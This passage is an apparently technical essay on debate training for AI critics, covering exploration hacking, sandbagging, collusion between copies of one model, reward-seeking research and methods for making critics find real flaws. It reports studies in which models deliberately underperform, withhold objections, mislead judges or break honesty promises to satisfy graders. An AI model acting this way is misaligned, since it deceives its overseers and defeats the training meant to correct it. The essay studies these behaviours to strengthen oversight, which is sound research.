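With a noisy judge, the rewards would rarely be equal. If the judge accepts the solution three times in four and votes eight times, the same complaint might earn 0.125 in one debate and 0.375 in another. The update then reflects random differences in reward, which average out over many groups and never push the critic toward an objection that no group contains.

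A developer is unlikely to sample hundreds of critiques of one solution, so a critic is most likely to learn a rarely tried objection from successes on other problems. For example, testing a formula on a very small case exposes flaws in thousands of solutions. If the critic does this in one critique out of 1,000, it will do it about 16 times over 1,000 groups of 16 critiques, and each success makes it more likely to try the same test on other problems. Such successes help much less with an objection that depends on noticing something peculiar to one solution.

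Training can also make an untried objection rarer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes how reinforcement learning on checkable rewards can collapse onto a few strategies, because outputs with an above-average advantage become more likely and the rest become less likely. Suppose stock complaints grow from 60% of a critic's output to 95%, and everything else shrinks in proportion. The probability of the decisive objection then falls from 0.001 to 0.000125, and the share of groups that contain it falls from 1.6% to 0.2%. The rewards never penalized the objection; it became rarer only because the stock complaints became more common.

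There is some evidence that models struggle with hard tasks because they rarely sample successful attempts, rather than because they are unable to learn from them. *TrajEvolve* (2026) reports that a base model training as an agent in complex environments produces too few successful attempts to learn from. Adding improved versions of the model's attempts made it learn faster from the start, and the advantage was larger in a simulated online shop with a great many possible actions. The study had no critic or judge, but a critic searching for a subtle flaw faces a similar shortage of successful attempts.

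### Why a flat reward curve is ambiguous

When the critic's reward stops rising, training may have reached only a local equilibrium. To state the difference from a global one exactly, let u(a, c) be the critic's average reward when the proposer uses policy a and the critic uses policy c. A policy here means a model's whole way of responding, across all debates. Since the two rewards add up to 1, the proposer's average is 1 − u(a, c). The pair is an approximate global equilibrium if, for every alternative critic c′ and every alternative proposer a′,

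u(a, c′) ≤ u(a, c) + ε and u(a′, c) ≥ u(a, c) − ε.

Neither side could then gain more than ε by switching to any other policy. In a local equilibrium, this needs to hold only for policies close to the current ones.

A critic can get stuck in a local equilibrium when a better method raises the reward only once it is complete. For example, a critic might win 40% of debates by complaining about skipped steps. It would win 80% by redoing the whole calculation, but only 20% with the muddled objection that a half-finished calculation produces. Every small move toward recalculating therefore lowers the reward, so training pushes the critic back to complaining about skipped steps.

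Alternatively, the critic may already be able to redo the calculation but do so only once in 1,000 debates. Its average reward is then 0.4004 instead of 0.4. This isn't strictly a local equilibrium, because redoing the calculation slightly more often would increase the reward. But nobody could see the difference on a reward curve, and the training run may end before the difference grows.

In self-play, the curve can also be flat because both players are improving at the same rate. To check for this in their debate runs, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, while later critics did better against a fixed proposer only during roughly the first quarter. Beyond those points, the researchers saw no consistent progress on either side and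 no clear sign of the players cycling through the same strategies.

This check makes hidden improvement an unlikely explanation for the plateau, but it can't show that the plateau was a global equilibrium. All the opponents came from the same run, so none would have used an objection that the run never discovered. The critic also stopped improving well before the proposer did, which could mean that little was left to find or that it had settled early on complaints about skipped steps.

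### Withholding an objection on purpose

The critics discussed so far miss the decisive objection by accident, but a model might also avoid it deliberately. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and researchers mostly use the word for evaluations, where a model might hide a skill to get a lower score. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain outputs during reinforcement learning so that training doesn't reinforce them.

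Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking relative to a set of outputs that the developer hopes training will produce. Two conditions have to hold:

- *Systematic under-sampling.* On a non-negligible part of the training tasks, the model produces the desired outputs so rarely that training gets almost no signal to reinforce them.
- *Latent ability.* The model could produce them. It does so readily when given a prompt with much the same meaning, or after a small change to its weights.

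For a critic, the desired output is the decisive objection. Both conditions hold if, for example, a model reliably reports that a function fails on empty input when asked to review it, but complains about the variable names instead in practically every critique when it is the critic in a debate about the same function.

The informal definition by Jang and colleagues requires the model to act strategically, but their formal conditions don't specify why the outputs are missing. Those conditions would also hold if training had simply collapsed onto complaints about variable names. The researchers present their tests of latent ability as possible heuristics and invite improvements. The cause matters to a developer choosing a remedy, because more varied sampling should help a critic that has fallen into a habit, but a model that avoids the objection on purpose could go on avoiding it.

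Jang and colleagues distinguish three patterns of exploration hacking. A model that avoids all high-reward outputs keeps the reward curve flat, so the training run looks like a failure. A model that partly holds back may improve for a while, then level off far below its best. And a model may earn nearly the highest possible reward while avoiding only the specific behavior the developer wanted. The last pattern seems the most worrying for debate, because a critic could earn high reward by winning most of its debates with honest objections while staying silent about one kind of flaw.

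Jang and colleagues also list several requirements for doing this, and a model that misses any of them would fail. It has to recognize that it is in training and that its outputs will shape later versions of it. It has to be inclined to reason about that. It then has to work out an effective plan, carry it out consistently, and keep doing so while training pushes the other way.

### Two copies of one model

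A zero-sum reward discourages collusion between two players who each care only about their own reward, because whatever the proposer gains from the critic's silence, the critic loses. In the Kenton runs, however, the same weights play both roles. Suppose the critic would get 0.9 and the proposer 0.1 if the critic named a flaw, but 0.2 and 0.8 if it kept quiet. The total is 1 either way, so if the model has some other objective, such as keeping people from learning about a kind of security hole, it can stay silent without reducing its combined reward across the two roles. The copies don't need to communicate, since each can expect the other to do what it would do itself.

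Buhl and colleagues worry that debaters might withhold good counterarguments that they don't want humans to know about. Giving the two debaters separate weights wouldn't necessarily help, because two models with similar training might share the same objective. It would also double the memory they take up, as Kenton and colleagues point out.

However, training compares critiques of the same solution, so it favors a critique that earns 0.9 over one that earns 0.2, regardless of the model's total reward as proposer and critic. Once the critic names the flaw, training makes it more likely to do so again. The two copies can therefore keep colluding only if the sampled critiques almost never include the objection, which makes this kind of collusion a form of exploration hacking.

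It would be hard for a critic to withhold the decisive objection throughout training. In a run with 10,000 groups of 16 critiques, a critic that raises the objection once in every 1,000 critiques will raise it about 160 times. To keep the chance of raising it at all during the run down to 1.6%, the critic would have to raise it at a rate of only one in ten million. The reward would probably train away occasional or half-hearted restraint, but it can't correct restraint that is almost perfectly consistent. Whether a model can be that consistent is an empirical question.

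### Models fine-tuned to underperform

Jang and colleagues tested deliberate withholding outside debate. They fine-tuned open models with 14 billion parameters to underperform on selected programming and biology tasks, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded good performance. Some models kept underperforming on those tasks throughout, while their performance on other tasks held steady or improved. Models with a weaker tendency to underperform recovered much of their ability.

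The countermeasures worked well. Jang and colleagues had other language models monitor the outputs. Even when these monitors saw only the final answers, they reliably distinguished the underperforming models from smaller ones that scored badly because they lacked the ability. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the weights temporarily improved the suppressed performance, which would be unexpected in a model without the ability. Training on good examples restored the ability quickly, within ten steps in one case. In another, the examples came from a much smaller model.

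The study did not test critics, and I doubt that all of this would carry over to them. A monitor can inspect a suspicious bug in a program, but a critique that makes two fair points and leaves out a third looks the same as one from a critic that missed the third. To suspect the omission, the monitor would have to find the flaw itself, and a developer with such a monitor could use it as the critic. Good examples would also be harder to get, because someone has to know what a thorough critic would have said, at least on problems similar enough for the training to transfer.

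Resistance was harder to keep up on tasks that awarded partial credit, because different attempts passed different tests and so earned different rewards. This is more encouraging for debate, since a judge that votes eight times also gives partial credit. A critique that only hints at the flaw might win one more vote than the rest, and training could build on the hint. This helps only if real hints move the judge more reliably than bluster does.

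The models in these experiments also reasoned openly about underperforming, which made them easier to catch. Jang and colleagues used one model family and one algorithm, and they acknowledge that stronger or more varied training might have recovered more of the hidden ability.

The researchers had trained these models to behave this way, so they also tested whether leading models would do so without such training. When told only that they were in reinforcement learning, most models either answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons, without reasoning about how training would change them. When the prompt also supplied a motive and a plan, accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many other models reasoned about their situation but did not act on that reasoning.

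In a further test, 12 models had to discover the facts about their training by reading files. A model that classified the responses labeled 23.3% as exploration hacking when the files gave full information and 17.9% when they gave the least information. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. I'm a little less comfortable with that conclusion because of the 17.9%, although the rate varied between models and the test was a variant of one meant to give them a motive for hiding their abilities. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this audit.

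### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tried something similar in debate. They prompted the proposer to give a wrong final answer. In one set of runs with the weakened judge, they also prompted the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by attacking correct answers and defending wrong ones. The rewards stayed the same as in ordinary debate.

At first the models did as instructed. The proposer jumped to answers that its own work didn't support, and sometimes remarked that it was supposed to be wrong. The critic overlooked obvious errors or conceded to plainly faulty mathematics. With training, the proposer stopped following its instructions and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy came close to that of a normally prompted proposer in each version of the game, and late in training Kenton and colleagues could no longer tell the two apart. They suggest that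 solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

This is unsurprising because models follow an instruction like this one inconsistently. If the proposer ignores it in only 5% of attempts, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one honest attempt for training to reinforce. Jang and colleagues found the same contrast between instructions and fine-tuning. On one programming benchmark, a model that was only instructed to underperform recovered full performance within 100 training steps, while a model fine-tuned to underperform stayed well below it for more than 500. Kenton and colleagues themselves call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test" and leave learned misalignment to future work.

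The misaligned critic's results are harder to interpret because half of its instructions agreed with its reward, which is higher when a critic persuades the judge to reject a correct answer. Under the weakened judge, this critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing, and training did not correct this. Critics with ordinary prompts bluffed under this judge too. The judge accepted the misaligned critic's false claims and became less accurate, but the proposer learned about as well as it did against a normally prompted critic.

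The other half of the instructions was to defend wrong answers, which matters here because it spares the proposer. The reward discouraged this, so if the critic stopped doing it, that would be direct evidence that debate training can break a habit of sparing the proposer. The averages for reward, accuracy and judge performance don't separate the two halves of the instructions. The researchers could check at intervals through training what share of wrong answers the critic defended, which would be easy to compute because they know which answers are wrong.

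### Reward-seeking as a counterweight

A critic that withholds an objection usually gives up reward, so a strong tendency to pursue reward should make withholding less likely. Researchers call this tendency reward-seeking, meaning that the model forms a view of what its grader rewards and acts on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, which is earning a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. A critic that considered inventing a quotation, but named a real flaw instead because it expected the judge to check, would be reward-seeking without reward hacking.

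In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to measure reward-seeking even when a model doesn't mention graders in its reasoning. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents imply that the grader prefers one behavior and somebody else, such as the company's leadership, prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then does what its documents imply the grader prefers, its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

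The researchers applied this to models saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. Early in the run, it broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with the grader, though more on some than on others, while their preferences between other authorities changed little.

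The trend may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too short or too narrow, or the effect may depend on the model. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking.

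*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a possible explanation for why training would produce this tendency. It proposes that training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. Working out what the grader wants can help on every kind of task, so it can be selected more widely than a trick that works on only one kind.

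*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The measurements are meant to help researchers compare and test explanations like this one, which are still mostly qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

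The earlier sampling example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training samples 10,000 groups of 16 outputs, split evenly among the environments, and two strategies each start with a probability of 0.001 per output. One works everywhere and the other works in a single environment. With ten environments, the specialized strategy appears in about 16 groups where it can earn a reward. With 1,000 environments, only ten groups come from the environment where it works, and it most likely appears in none of them. The general strategy appears in about 160 groups in both cases.

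Debate training covers many questions but usually has one judge, so learning what that judge rewards helps a critic on almost every question. If the judge rewards accurate objections, a reward-seeking critic has good reason to look for the decisive one and none to withhold it for the proposer's sake. This is probably the best argument that debate training would discourage deliberate withholding.

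Seeking reward only partly helps a critic find the decisive objection. A reward-seeking critic looks for whatever the judge will accept, so it would be as willing to bluff as to find a flaw if bluffing won as often. It also can't use an objection it hasn't come across. Wanting to win doesn't help the critic escape a local equilibrium it doesn't know it is in, except perhaps by making it search harder in its private reasoning.

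Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking can be terminal or instrumental. A terminal reward-seeker seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one seeks it to protect another objective, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. An instrumental reward-seeker might argue hard in almost every debate but keep quiet about the few flaws that relate to that other objective. The test with invented documents can't distinguish the two types, because both follow the grader.

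Meinke worries mainly about behavior outside training. He argues that competent reward-seekers behave well under oversight but misbehave once they expect graders to be absent, hackable or imperfect. The judges in debate are imperfect by design. A reward-seeking critic would name flaws while a judge's verdict was at stake, but would lose that motive when a company used the same model to review code and nobody scored the review.

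### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues show how much their safety case depends on ruling these problems out. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. It receives a batch of questions, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would otherwise take one or two weeks of human labor, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center.

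The argument that this agent is safe rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment, because training continues on the work the agent does there.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

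A critic that misses or withholds the decisive objection undermines the first claim. Buhl and colleagues divide that claim into three parts. First, somebody has to prove that an efficient pair of models at equilibrium exists. Second, the developer has to show that training has reached a local equilibrium, which it can do by observing that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. Third, it has to show that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

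The last step is by far the weakest. The main evidence that training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic time is that efficient algorithms exist for solving simple games whose strategies fit in a table, and debate between language models is not such a game. Buhl and colleagues then treat exploration hacking as the main remaining danger, a judgment they describe as mostly a hunch. They consider it reasonable to assume that a system can't manipulate training in more elaborate ways unless it is extremely superhuman.

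I think they give too little weight to accident. They acknowledge that training might get stuck and never reach the global equilibrium, and say they have no good evidence against this. But deliberate withholding requires a critic to be aware of its training, plan and act consistently, while an accidental gap requires only that a useful objection starts out rare. On the evidence so far, accident seems the more likely problem in current critics. Kenton and colleagues, for example, saw their critic settle on two kinds of complaint without any sign that it was hiding something.

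Buhl and colleagues call for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up substantially higher reward from strategies they haven't tried. Such a guarantee would help whether a critic never tries the decisive objection or deliberately withholds it, and it would not require anyone to define scheming or establish what a model intends. Nobody currently knows how to obtain a robust one, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument. They also warn that exploration is much less useful if the reward is unreliable. If the judge is easily fooled, a critic that explores more widely may only find more persuasive false objections.

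Even if training were proven to have reached an approximate global equilibrium, the critic might still never mention rare flaws. Suppose one kind of sabotage appears in one answer out of 1,000. Exposing it every time can raise the critic's average reward by at most 0.001, so a critic that never mentions it could still be within ε = 0.01 of the best possible play. Buhl and colleagues address this in the fourth claim of the safety case. They assume that every remaining error does the worst damage it could, then ask how many errors it would take to cause unacceptable harm. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions and sabotages one in 1,000, the developer has to show that ten well-chosen acts of sabotage would not cause unacceptable harm.

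## Training and prompting methods that make critics find more flaws

Debate training rewards a critic for winning the verdict. To make it find more real flaws, a developer can train it on known flaws, reward it for being right instead of persuasive, have another model check its claims, or give it more attempts and better tools. The best method depends on why the critic fails. It may lack the skill to find a flaw, fail to express it, never try the objection that would work, or withhold it on purpose. Many of these methods need ground truth, an independent way to know what is right, which is missing on the tasks where developers most need oversight.

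### Planting flaws for the critic to find

OpenAI's CriticGPT, now mostly of historical interest, learned from bugs that people had hidden in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it in four steps:

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, edited a subtle bug into it, and described the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
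3. The contractor rated four critiques of the program, three by models and one consisting of the bug description. The ratings covered whether a critique caught the bug, left out anything serious, or raised false or petty complaints.
4. A reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well with the reward model.

In the second step, the contractor acts like a proposer looking for errors the critic misses, but somebody knows where the error is. This makes critiques easier to rate, because a contractor reading ordinary code may not notice that a critique has left out something important. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

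CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors from the same pool did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mostly because the human reviews were short, and less because the contractors lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult. By a rough extrapolation, a critic without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT.

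On natural bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But a contractor had already caught each of those bugs, so they are weak evidence about whether the critic finds errors that people miss. A better test used ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time, compared with 6% when second contractors saw no critique. Part of this difference may come from critiques that persuaded contractors of flaws that weren't real, since the contractors had no known bug to compare the critique with.

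Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + L × number of comments.

Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 with two comments and another scores 1.7 with four. If each comment adds L = 0.1 to the score, the first wins by 2.2 to 2.1, but at L = 0.2 the second wins by 2.5 to 2.4. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best, because they would have to collect data and train a separate model at each setting to find out. Even after training, the critic raised false or petty complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims, but in debate nobody edits the critique before the judge reads it.

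Planted flaws mainly improve the critic's skill. They also help with expression, since the ratings favor critiques that describe the bug. The method needs ground truth about only one flaw, which is much easier to get than ground truth about the whole answer. However, someone has to understand a flaw to plant it, so the method doesn't work for obfuscated arguments. The programs were also short, and the study did not cover bugs spread over many lines. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant subtler and more natural errors. That could extend the method to flaws that people wouldn't think of, although a model could protect some kind of flaw by never planting it.

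### Rewarding correct verdicts and useful advice

If a developer has the answers to a set of problems, the critic's reward can depend on them directly. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems and two models, an actor and a critic, and trained only the critic. The actor writes a solution, the critic judges it and gives advice, and the actor revises the solution.

The obvious reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In preliminary runs, this produced a cautious critic that protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Rewarding the improvement over the first answer had much the same effect, as one would expect, because the critic can't change whether the first answer was right. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. This produced an aggressive critic that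 corrected more wrong answers but also led the actor to change right ones to wrong ones.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability q. If it urges a change, the actor fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Let g be the extra reward for fixing a wrong answer and ℓ the reward lost by spoiling a right one. Urging a change pays only if

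q × f × g > (1 − q) × b × ℓ.

If q = 0.5, f = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the critic compares 0.1 with 0.2 under the first reward, where g and ℓ are both 1, and stays quiet. Under the third reward, ℓ is only 0.2, so the critic compares 0.1 with 0.04 and always urges a change.

*ReCrit* (2026) uses finer-grained rewards: 1 for a corrected answer, 0.6 for a right answer that stays right, −0.1 for a wrong answer that stays wrong, and −1 for a right answer that becomes wrong. That makes g = 1.1 and ℓ = 1.6, so the critic in the example would compare 0.11 with 0.32 and stay quiet. Changing the rewards changes how confident the critic must be before it criticizes an answer, but doesn't directly teach it to tell which answers are wrong.

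Xi and colleagues therefore train that ability first. In stage one, the critic's reward is

r_dis = 1 if its verdict on the solution is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Stage two adds the reward for a correct revision, r_refine, and keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts:

r_refine + 0.2 × r_dis − β × (distance from the stage-one critic).

The last term discourages the critic from losing what it learned in stage one. Both stages also limit how far the critic can move from its starting point.

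On a standard set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter actor got 36.9% right by itself. After revising with advice from a critic trained only by imitation, it got 44.2% right, and with the two-stage critic it got 48.6%. The 4.4-point difference between the two critics measures the method better than the 11.7-point gain over no critic, because any revision gives the actor a second attempt. The critic's verdicts improved much more, from 66.5% correct with imitation alone to 82.8% with both stages. Removing stage one lowered the actor's accuracy after revision to 47.6%, and removing stage two lowered it to 45.9%. On another set of problems, the imitation-trained critic lowered the actor's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5%, while the two-stage critic raised it to 56.7%.

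Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, similarly found that a critic could become much better at judging solutions while barely helping the actor improve them. Training the critic on about 10,000 examples raised the accuracy of its verdicts on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult high school math competition, from 51.8% to 80.6%, but its advice raised the actor's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks, because a critic that rejected everything would have been right about 86% of the time if the test solutions were wrong as often as the actor's usual ones. The researchers also found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through faulty reasoning and gave vague advice.

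Their remedy is a double reward,

R = R_j + λ × R_r.

R_j is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_r is the share of the actor's revisions that are right, and it counts only when the first solution was wrong and the critic said so. If two of eight revisions succeed and λ is 1, the critic earns 1.25. Because revisions are expensive to sample, training starts with λ = 0 and switches to λ = 1 later. The actor's accuracy after one revision, in percent, was as follows (R1-Qwen-14B is the stronger reasoning model):

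| Critic's training | Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad problems | R1-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | R1-Qwen-14B, Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 77.7 |
| Imitation | 15.0 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Then rewards for correct verdicts | 18.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 80.4 |
| Then rewards for useful advice too | 21.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 80.3 |

Rewarding useful advice clearly helped the weaker model, though some of the improvement may come from the additional training. For the stronger model, most of the gain came from rewarding correct verdicts alone.

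Both methods improve skill and expression. They are a natural response to the discriminator-critique gap, because a critic that can only detect that an answer is wrong gets less reward than one whose explanation helps the actor fix it. But an actor is a much easier audience than a debate judge, because it is about as capable as the critic and its only task is to improve the answer. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with the correct answers was slow to persuade its weaker judge. A critic can also help an actor by giving away the solution. Tang and colleagues removed critiques that did this from the imitation data, because such critiques don't have to identify a flaw.

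A critic can collect much of the reward for correct verdicts on easy cases. *MADA-RL* (2026) addresses this by comparing the critic with the models whose answers it reads. The relevant part of its training signal is

2 × (critic's correctness − generators' average accuracy).

A correct critic gets a reward of 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 if one of four generators is right, and nothing if all four are. This favors critics that notice errors others would miss, which is what debate needs.

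All these methods need known answers during training, though not afterwards. A developer could train a critic on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to research questions without them. The evidence for this is encouraging but narrow. On a set of university-level theorem questions outside the training data, the two-stage critic of Xi and colleagues raised the 3-billion-parameter actor's accuracy from 15.1% to 16.8%, compared with 15.3% for the imitation-trained critic. These questions are still mathematical, and judging an open-ended research report is a very different task.

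### Using tests to decide how far to trust the critic

For code, the result of running a program can replace a known answer. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a coder and a critic together. The coder writes eight programs for each task, and a sandbox runs tests on them. For each program, the critic writes a short diagnosis and then estimates the probability that the program will pass.

The critic has three things to learn: to predict the test result, to score passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong library call. Its loss is

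L = L_verdict + 0.5 × L_ranking + 0.2 × L_diagnosis.

The coder learns from the tests and, to a varying degree, from the critic. Its training signal for each program is

A + α × ρ × S.

The term A is the program's test result compared with the other seven, and S is the critic's score for it compared with its scores for the other seven, both in standard deviations. The constant α is 0.5. The trust term ρ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores for all eight programs. If ρ is 0.6, a program that the critic scores one standard deviation above average gets an extra 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3. If the critic tends to give failing programs higher scores, ρ is negative, and an above-average score then lowers a program's total.

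An 8-billion-parameter model had an average pass rate of 48.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for a coder trained on test results alone. It also resolved 18.3% of real software issues, up from 14.6%. Part of the improvement comes from using the critic after training, when its diagnoses guide up to three rounds of attempts. With only one round, the average pass rate was 46.9%. Without the trust term, when the coder always trusted the critic fully, the average fell to 46.0%.

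The trained critic ranked a passing program above a failing one with a probability of 72.8%, compared with 60.4% for a frozen critic that only followed a prompt. Training the critic and the coder together worked better than training the critic first and the coder afterwards, which agrees with the view of Kenton and colleagues that a critic should learn alongside the model it criticizes.

This method mainly improves the critic's skill, and it avoids one of debate's worst incentives because the critic gains nothing when a program fails. But it requires tests for every training task, as Cao and He acknowledge. If all eight programs fail, ρ can't measure anything, so the critic's advice gets no trust in the cases where the tests give the coder the least information. The critic also learns to predict test results instead of correctness. If the tests never include empty input, the critic has no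 incentive to mention that the program fails on it.

### Checking that the reported flaws are real

A reward for correct verdicts has a loophole, which is that a critic can reject a flawed proof for an invented reason and still get full reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a way to close it. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). At first, its reward depended only on how close this score was to an expert's:

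R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

The researchers then had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward multiplies the two parts,

R = R_score × R_meta,

apart from a requirement to use the right format. A verifier that gives the right score for an invented reason now earns 1 × 0 = 0.

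The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the meta-verifier that rated the analyses had also supplied part of the training reward. The verifier may have learned to write analyses that this particular meta-verifier rates highly.

Shao and colleagues also used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof, and the meta-verifier runs several checks on each analysis that reports a problem. An analysis is confirmed if most of its checks support it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a real problem, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs are sent to an expert or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely,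 and in quality checks the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

This is the most promising approach for debate, because checking a reported problem is easier than finding one and so requires less from whoever supplies the ground truth. Experts are still necessary at the start, and the automatic stage can pass errors from one verifier to the next. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, proofs that contain it get a 1, and the next verifier is trained to treat such proofs as sound. The reward also doesn't depend on listing every error. A proof with two fatal errors deserves a 0 whichever one the verifier names, so a model could deliberately leave out the other without losing any reward.

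The same training also rewards the proof writer for admitting its mistakes, whereas a proposer in a debate usually loses if it admits a flaw. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the writer's assessment of it. If the proof is fatally flawed, a writer that explains why can still earn the 24%, while one that calls it perfect earns nothing.

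The researchers whose Qwen critic condemned every solution suggested a related fix, which they did not test. They would penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer could show that an objection was spurious. This needs no expert labels, but it relies on the proposer to check the objections, and the proposer gains by discrediting all of them, real or not. Somebody still has to decide whether the proposer has shown an objection to be spurious.

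Suppose a stock complaint wins 40% of the time and the proposer exposes it 50% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the critic's average reward is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it does better to concede. An objection to an obvious real flaw might win 80% of the time and be wrongly dismissed 10% of the time, for an average of 0.7. But an objection to a subtle flaw that wins 50% of the time and draws the penalty 60% of the time also averages −0.1. The penalty would then discourage the critic from raising the objections that are most useful in a debate. A checker like the meta-verifier could also wrongly dismiss these objections, but its reward doesn't depend on who wins.

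Other ways of giving the critic an honest alternative have had little success so far. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary runs, and the results were no better than with no critic. One of their prompts told a critic that couldn't find an error to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. Following this advice would help the judge without inventing a flaw, but training on the verdict overrode it, as it did the other prompt. A prompt can improve a critic that isn't trained further, but its effect is unlikely to last if training rewards something else.

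### More attempts, better tools and different critics

A critic that misses a flaw once may find it on another attempt. Shao and colleagues used repeated attempts on their hardest problems. The model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The search could stop early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Expert graders found that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real errors in its own proofs.

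Repetition works well only if each attempt has some chance of success. Suppose each analysis finds a certain flaw 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, 64 of them will find it at least once with probability

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%.

The 5% could also be an average over two equally common kinds of flaw, one that the critic finds on 10% of attempts and one that it never finds. In that case, after 64 attempts it would have found nearly all of the first kind and none of the second, or about 50% of all flaws. More attempts would hardly change this.

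False alarms also add up as a developer samples more critiques. If each analysis of a sound proof has a 2% chance of reporting an invented problem, 64 analyses will produce at least one false report 73% of the time. The developer therefore needs a way to check the critiques, such as a meta-verifier. In debate training, choosing the critique that most damages the proposer's score would select for persuasive false alarms along with real flaws.

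Longer reasoning also improves a critic's skill, but only if the critic uses the extra space to check something new. Tang and colleagues' imitation-trained critics, based on Qwen2.5-14B, wrote fewer than 500 tokens on average, which leaves little room to redo a competition problem. Lu and colleagues suggested that models that already check their work while solving a problem have less to gain.

Tools can help a critic more, because they also help the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave their critics no calculator, search or way to run code, so the judge had to rely on what the critics said about a disputed calculation. A critic that can run a program may find an input that crashes it, and the judge can then repeat the test. The judge needs ground truth about only that one small claim, not the whole answer, so tools can be used on many tasks that have no known answers. They help less when the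 dispute is about whether an experiment measures the right thing.

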